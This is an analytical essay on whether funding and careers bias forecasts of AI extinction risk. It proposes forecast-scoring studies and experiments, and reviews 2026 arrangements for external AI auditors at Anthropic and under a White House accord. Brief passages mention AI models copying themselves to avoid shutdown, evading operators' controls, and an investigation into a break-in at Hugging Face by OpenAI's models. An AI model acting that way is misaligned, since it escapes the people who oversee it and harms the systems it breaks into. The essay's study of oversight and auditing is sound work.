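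Nobody has measured how employment affects these forecasts. None of these studies recorded what people believed before they joined a company or accepted a safety grant (*x* in the earlier equation). Industry and academic researchers differ so little that there is almost no difference to explain, although selection in the opposite direction could be hiding a real employment effect. For full-time safety researchers, the data are consistent with employment explaining none of their extra concern or a good part of it. Selection probably explains more, since people with no career at stake can be at least as worried.

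Sharing knowledge closed only part of the gap between FRI's two groups. Eight weeks of argument reduced it from about 25 percentage points to 20, and events outside the project caused some of that reduction. FRI also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but FRI calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

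The remaining 95% isn't necessarily bias. The two groups disagree about how much weight to give a long theoretical argument and how quickly the world can change, and people can differ on both whoever funds them. The finding does mean that a safety researcher and a superforecaster could both correctly predict every AI result of the next few years and still give very different probabilities of extinction.

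## How to test whether funding or careers shape forecasts of AI risk

One-off surveys can't separate the effect of a job from the beliefs people brought to it. Better tests would use dated forecasts from people whose incentives changed or differed for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. If money biases these forecasts, relying on safety donors should raise people's estimates of AI risk, and relying on AI companies should lower them.

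### Scoring forecasts by who paid the forecaster

The simplest test uses questions that have already resolved. Researchers would need each forecaster's probability, the date of the forecast, and a record of who was paying the forecaster at the time. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance has a signed error of +30 points if it didn't happen and −70 if it did. "Yes" has to mean more danger or faster progress on every question, or an alarmist's positive and negative errors will cancel out.

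If safety-funded forecasters had a higher average error than company-funded ones on the same questions, that would be evidence of a funding effect. An average error of −20 points in both groups would be a shared mistake that the difference in funding can't explain.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has done part of this work by comparing the accuracy of experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. It could sort the same forecasts by each participant's source of income. The four AI results on which the experts did better wouldn't be enough, because all four events happened and higher probabilities were therefore bound to score better. A fair test also has to include milestones that AI failed to reach.

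Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated. If progress is unexpectedly fast one year, most forecasts will turn out too low. If the errors on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as informative as the average from three independent questions, since 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3. One unusually fast or slow year could therefore make every company forecaster look complacent or every safety researcher look alarmist.

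Public forecasting websites hold many dated forecasts, but their scoring rules can produce errors unrelated to funding. Sempere and Lawsen proved that under the rule used by one site, Good Judgment Open, a forecaster who knows the right probability can sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher one. They also thought that someone could reach the top 100 on another site, Metaculus, within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. A copied forecast reflects the crowd's bias rather than the copier's, so copying would make safety staff and company staff look alike even if money affected them differently.

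### Why near-term accuracy only partly carries over to extinction

A forecast of extinction from AI combines at least two probabilities: that AI becomes powerful enough, and that people then fail to control it. Near-term questions mostly test the first. In FRI's eight-week debate, the worried group gave an 88% chance that AI will outperform people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. If such a catastrophe requires AI that capable, dividing each group's catastrophe forecast by its capability forecast gives a rough probability of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 23% for the worried group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all of their disagreement is therefore about whether people would fail to control such AI, and mathematics benchmarks can't settle that.

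Forecasters may also be less biased when others can soon check their forecasts. If Kunda is right about motivated reasoning, someone could be scrupulous about next year's benchmarks and biased about 2100. A large short-term error in the direction of the forecaster's interest would be a good reason to distrust their longer forecasts too, but a small one would not show that those forecasts are unbiased.

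Results from questions about control would carry over to forecasts of extinction better than results from questions about capability. Forecasters could predict how many times in the next two years an AI company will report that a model broke into a system without permission, or whether AI will cause an accident that kills at least 50 people by 2031. These events are far less severe than extinction, but they concern what AI does when something goes wrong, which is closer to what the two groups disagree about.

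### Following people who change jobs

An employment effect should appear when the same people change jobs. To look for it, researchers could ask a large group for the same forecast every year and record each person's employer and main funder each time. They could then fit this model:

log-odds of forecast = person effect + date effect + *b* × employment + error

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Log-odds reflect the fact that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a much bigger change of mind than a rise from 50% to 50.1%. The person effect is each forecaster's usual level of worry, so someone who was already at 20% before joining a safety group doesn't count as evidence that the job mattered. The date effect is anything that moved all forecasters at once, such as the release of a striking new model. Employment is 1 while the person works at a safety group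 and 0 otherwise, and *b* is its effect. Moves into AI companies need a separate *b* because its expected sign is opposite.

With only two surveys, *b* is the average change among people who moved minus the average change among people who stayed. Suppose 40 people join a safety group between the surveys and 160 don't change jobs. Suppose also that individual changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, so that someone who starts at 10% could easily end up at 4% or 23%. The standard error of *b* is then

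1 × √(1/40 + 1/160) ≈ 0.18

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. That requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% threshold and 0.84 for the power), which is 0.5 here, enough to raise a forecast from 10% to about 15%.

If the study instead found a *b* of zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.35. That would be good evidence against a large effect, because even at the ends of that interval, the job would move a 10% forecast only to about 7% or 14%.

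An effect of 0.5 in log-odds is small for this field. FRI's worried group, at 20%, and its sceptics, at 0.12%, differ by 5.3, so the study could detect an employment effect that accounted for only a tenth of that gap. But if 20 of the 40 movers had joined companies and 20 had joined safety groups, the smallest effect it could reliably detect for each group would be about 0.66, which would move a forecast from 10% to 18%.

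Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, followed the same AI researchers over time, but reported the change for the group as a whole, not for people who switched jobs. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 usable ones to the same person's earlier answers. In 2016 these 49 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2062, and in 2019 they moved that date to 2076.

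The date moved by only two years, from 2058 to 2060, between the whole 2016 sample and a separate group of researchers in 2019. The 14-year shift among the 49 was not statistically significant and may be noise, but individuals can change their minds while the field's average stays nearly the same.

Forty-nine people are far too few for a study of job changes. If ten of them had changed jobs, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power would have been about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to move a forecast from 10% to 23%. A new study that kept the same share of its original respondents would have to start with more than 1,400 people to finish with 200.

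Researchers also have to keep the question wording identical. In the 2019 survey, people asked for the year in which AI would reach a given probability expected it 57% sooner than people asked for the probability for a given year. The median chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad" was 2% in that survey, against 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022. The surveys differed in their samples and definitions, and the gap between these medians is 0.95 in log-odds, nearly twice the effect the 200-person study is meant to find.

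FRI could run a proper version with its LEAP panel, using the May and June 2026 wave as the first measurement. An earlier wave had 277 respondents. If one in ten moved to a different kind of employer each year, LEAP would have 40 movers in about a year and a half. It would need to record employers and keep track of people who left the field, who matter most and are the most likely to stop answering.

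The main way this design could mislead is that people may change jobs because they have already changed their minds. Someone who becomes worried in March and joins a safety group in September will show a rise between two annual surveys, although the job caused none of it. More frequent surveys would help to separate the possibilities:

| Forecasts of AI risk | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Rise before people join a safety group, then stay level | Worry led them to the job |
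| Rise after they join and fall after they leave | The job's incentives or the influence of colleagues |
| Rise after they join and stay high after they leave | They learned something, or convinced themselves for good |
| Rise equally among people who stay in their old jobs | News about AI |

The third pattern is ambiguous because both knowledge and motivated beliefs can persist after someone leaves a job. One partial check is to ask the same people about a danger their new job doesn't involve, such as an earthquake, much as Laxminarayan and colleagues checked meningitis reports against measles. If people who change jobs raise their estimates of that danger too, they may have become more pessimistic in general.

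Fellowships could provide a fairer comparison. Suppose a safety programme scores 500 applicants and takes the top 50. The applicants ranked 40th to 50th should be very similar to those ranked 51st to 60th, including in how worried they are, but only the first group gets the money and the job. The programme could ask every applicant for a forecast and ask again a year later. If the fellows became more worried than the applicants who just missed, the fellowship probably caused it. A single year's intake would put only about ten people in each group, which is much too few, so several programmes would need to pool their data. Fellows also spend the year reading about AI risk, and some rejected applicants will find similar work elsewhere.

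### What the FTX collapse could show

The bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is close to a natural experiment. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had been making grants for AI safety among other causes. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Unlike most job changes, the bankruptcy wasn't the grantees' choice, and its cause, a financial scandal, had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

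The test compares safety researchers who lost FTX money with similar researchers funded by other donors, before and after FTX's collapse. Suppose both groups put the risk at 20% in October 2022, and a year later those who lost their grants put it at 22% and the others at 28%. The FTX grantees' estimates would have risen, but by 6 points less than the other group's. A critic could reasonably take that as evidence that the grants had been keeping their estimates higher. If both groups' estimates changed by the same amount, that would be evidence against an effect of losing FTX money in particular.

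The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. A before-and-after study of FTX grantees alone would mostly measure how they reacted to ChatGPT.

Losing a grant could push a researcher's forecasts of AI risk in either direction. Any bias should shrink in researchers who leave the field, because they no longer need AI to look dangerous, but it could grow in those who apply to another safety donor. If a study groups them together, the two effects could cancel. Analyzing the leavers separately wouldn't solve the problem, because less worried researchers may be more likely to leave. A study could instead sort people by the share of their income that came from FTX before the collapse, which they couldn't change afterwards, and first check whether a larger loss made people more likely to leave. If it did, and if funding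 biases forecasts, then forecasts should have fallen most among those who had depended most on FTX.

Only forecasts dated before November 2022 are useful, because people who try to remember what they believed then may unconsciously adjust the memory to fit what they believe now. FRI's tournament ended in October 2022, and in September the Future Fund had announced large prizes for essays that could change its own forecasts about AI in either direction. The prize essays would be a poor sample of what grantees believed, since the writers were trying to change the fund's forecasts. The tournament forecasts would be better, but only if enough participants had FTX money and FRI could ask the same people again.

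The collapse also damaged the reputation of effective altruism. Researchers close to FTX may have lowered their forecasts because they lost faith in the movement's judgment, including its judgment about AI. Comparing them with members of the movement who had no FTX grant would reduce this problem. Open Philanthropy also invited researchers who had lost FTX money to apply for funding, so some may have lost little income in the end.

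A later funding cut could also serve as a test, provided the donor's reason had nothing to do with AI risk. If a donor stops funding AI safety because the danger now looks smaller, grantees might lower their forecasts because they find the donor's reasoning convincing rather than because they lost income.

### The same file for different clients

To test AI evaluators, researchers could adapt the forensic experiment that randomly assigned experts to the prosecution or the defence. They would give every evaluator the same test results on an unnamed model and tell each one, at random, that the client was an AI company, a safety charity or a neutral body. Each evaluator would estimate, say, the probability that the model would evade its operators' controls within a year of release. The fee and instructions would have to be the same for all three clients.

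Comparison with the neutral body, which the forensic experiment lacked, would show which side's estimates had shifted. It would be evidence of bias toward alarm if evaluators working for the charity gave higher estimates than those working for the neutral body, and of bias toward calm if those working for the company gave lower ones. Equal estimates across all three groups, in a large enough sample, would be evidence against both biases.

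The experiment would need about 63 evaluators for each client, or 189 altogether, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take 392 for each client, or nearly 1,200 altogether. The smaller study might be possible if it included AI researchers in general, but finding enough qualified people for the larger one would be difficult.

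Keeping the purpose secret would also be hard. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, so a few conversations between participants would expose the deception. The client's name may also convey information, because an evaluator could reasonably guess that a safety charity commissions tests only when it has seen something worrying. Telling everyone that the client picked the model at random would remove that reason for different answers.

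Field's survey of AI researchers randomised only which article people read, and the forensic experiment didn't involve AI. An experiment on AI evaluators would also be too short to imitate a career, which is the forensic experiment's main weakness.

### Who will choose and pay the companies' auditors

This situation is about to arise in practice. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding and thought that AI companies should police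 themselves.

The companies have since committed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from 4 December in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The published commitments don't specify who will select the auditors or pay them. The companies are hiring the auditors, so presumably each company will do both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the complaint is easy to check against the accord's short list of commitments and seems correct.

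Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a pooled or government fund, but said that neither exists yet.

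The second arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR has said it takes no money from frontier AI companies.

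These arrangements can be set beside the two systems in the Gujarat trial:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Check on the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The factory | The factory | Little |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | A central fund | Engineers repeat 20% of readings |
| White House accord | Apparently the company | Not stated, presumably the company | A committee of the company's board |
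| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard for what Accenture must report |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Not Anthropic | METR publishes, with possible redactions |

In how auditors are chosen and paid, the accord looks much more like Gujarat's ordinary system than the system that cut false passes by about 80%. AI companies have more to lose from a scandal than textile plants do, and their auditors may be more careful. But a company that dislikes an auditor's first report will be free to hire a different auditor for the second.

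Refusing company money removes only one kind of dependence. METR still needs Anthropic to give it access, and a company that can't veto a report can decline to invite its writers back. If METR's money comes from donors who worry about AI, it may also have an incentive to find danger. Curi reports that critics have singled out METR staff for their ties to both effective altruism and the companies. One leader of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. Another METR employee had recently left Anthropic. The critics allege opposite biases, so they should have to predict which way METR's findings will be wrong.

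Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. It also treats financial dependence as a threat to their independence. By that standard, METR looks more independent than Accenture.

Having Accenture and METR in the same building makes a useful test possible, because Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR. If each assesses the same version of a model and records its findings before seeing the other's, anyone can compare the two. A single disagreement would show little, because a consulting firm and a research nonprofit use different methods. But if Accenture were consistently more reassuring over ten or twenty models, the case for a funding effect would be fairly strong, particularly if the difference disappeared on models from companies that pay neither of them.

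### Drawing auditors at random and paying them from a common fund

A system like Gujarat's would remove AI companies' control over who assesses them. Each company would pay a levy into a common fund, a public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, and a random draw would determine who assessed which company. The fund would pay evaluators a fixed fee, whatever the result. A second team would repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team which ones.

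The draw would be harder than it was for factories because there are few evaluators. Anthropic's current evaluators include METR, Accenture and SecureBio, but SecureBio specialises in biological risks and would be unsuited to a test of computer hacking. The draw would therefore have to be within each speciality, perhaps from only three or four names, after excluding anyone with shares in the company or a recent job there. Companies would also worry about an unfamiliar evaluator seeing their secrets, so the public body would have to check evaluators' security before adding them to the list.

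A common fund would free evaluators from dependence on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry. An evaluator that earns its income from AI audits does best if AI looks dangerous enough to need auditing but safe enough for companies to keep building it. Paying some evaluators from general taxation would help, though governments also have preferences about how dangerous AI looks.

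The levy would protect test results better than forecasts, because a second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack but has no measurement to repeat when checking a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction.

### Public records and disclosure

Forecasts would be easier to check if every organisation that publishes estimates of AI risk, whether a company or a safety group, had its staff answer the same questions each year and published the dated answers. Fixed questions would stop people from choosing only the ones that suit them. The records would also provide data for signed-error scores and job-change studies, and would make silent revisions obvious.

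Public scores also have weaknesses, particularly for rare events. Sempere and Lawsen describe a question on which the crowd's forecast is 5%. A forecaster who knows the event won't happen gains almost nothing by entering 0%, because the crowd's penalty on the Brier score is only 0.0025 (0.05²). By the same arithmetic, someone who exaggerates a rare danger from 0.1% to 5% loses almost nothing in a typical year. Contests that rank people against each other also discourage them from sharing what they know, and Sempere and Lawsen suspect this is why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come with no explanation.

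Putting names on the records might also push people toward their own organisation's consensus. To reduce this pressure, staff could submit their forecasts to an outside body, which would publish only the organisation's median at first and the individual forecasts several years later. Employers would then have less opportunity to punish inconvenient forecasts, and researchers would eventually get the individual data they need.

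Disclosing funding is easier and already common, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. These advisers recommended higher values when they had to disclose this incentive than when they didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the recommendations enough to compensate. Advisers may feel that disclosing the incentive entitles them to exaggerate, or they may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice.

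Readers also can't tell from a statement such as "the author receives safety grants" how much to subtract from the author's forecast. A disclosure would be more useful if it covered how much of the assessor's income depended on the funder, whether the funder could block publication, and how accurate the assessor's earlier forecasts had been. It should also cover career plans, because a researcher with no grant to declare may hope to work for an AI company, and a company employee may hope to move to a safety group.

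### Joint work by opponents

Disclosure leaves readers to correct for a bias themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the term "adversarial collaboration" for a study that people who disagree design together, agreeing beforehand on what each possible result would mean. FRI's eight-week debate between worried experts and sceptics was one such project. It narrowed the gap between them only a little, but it identified where they disagreed, which critics of either side could not have learned by looking up its funders.

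Elon Musk has similarly suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults, just as the US Army had an incentive to challenge the Air Force's missile counts. But rivals who expect to be reviewed in turn also have a reason to go easy on each other. Curi reports that some people think the idea is unlikely to happen because the competition is so fierce.

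This method would suit the question of whether careers bias AI forecasts. A critic of safety funding and a safety researcher could run the job-change study together using LEAP's panel. Before seeing any data, they would fix the wording of the forecast and decide which employers count as safety groups. They would also agree that a *b* above 0.35, with no rise in the year before people moved, would count as evidence for the critic, and that a confidence interval wholly below 0.5 would rule out the larger effect the critic had alleged. Both could be partly right, for example if the estimate were 0.4 and the interval ran from 0.31 to 0.49, though an interval that narrow would require more than 400 movers.
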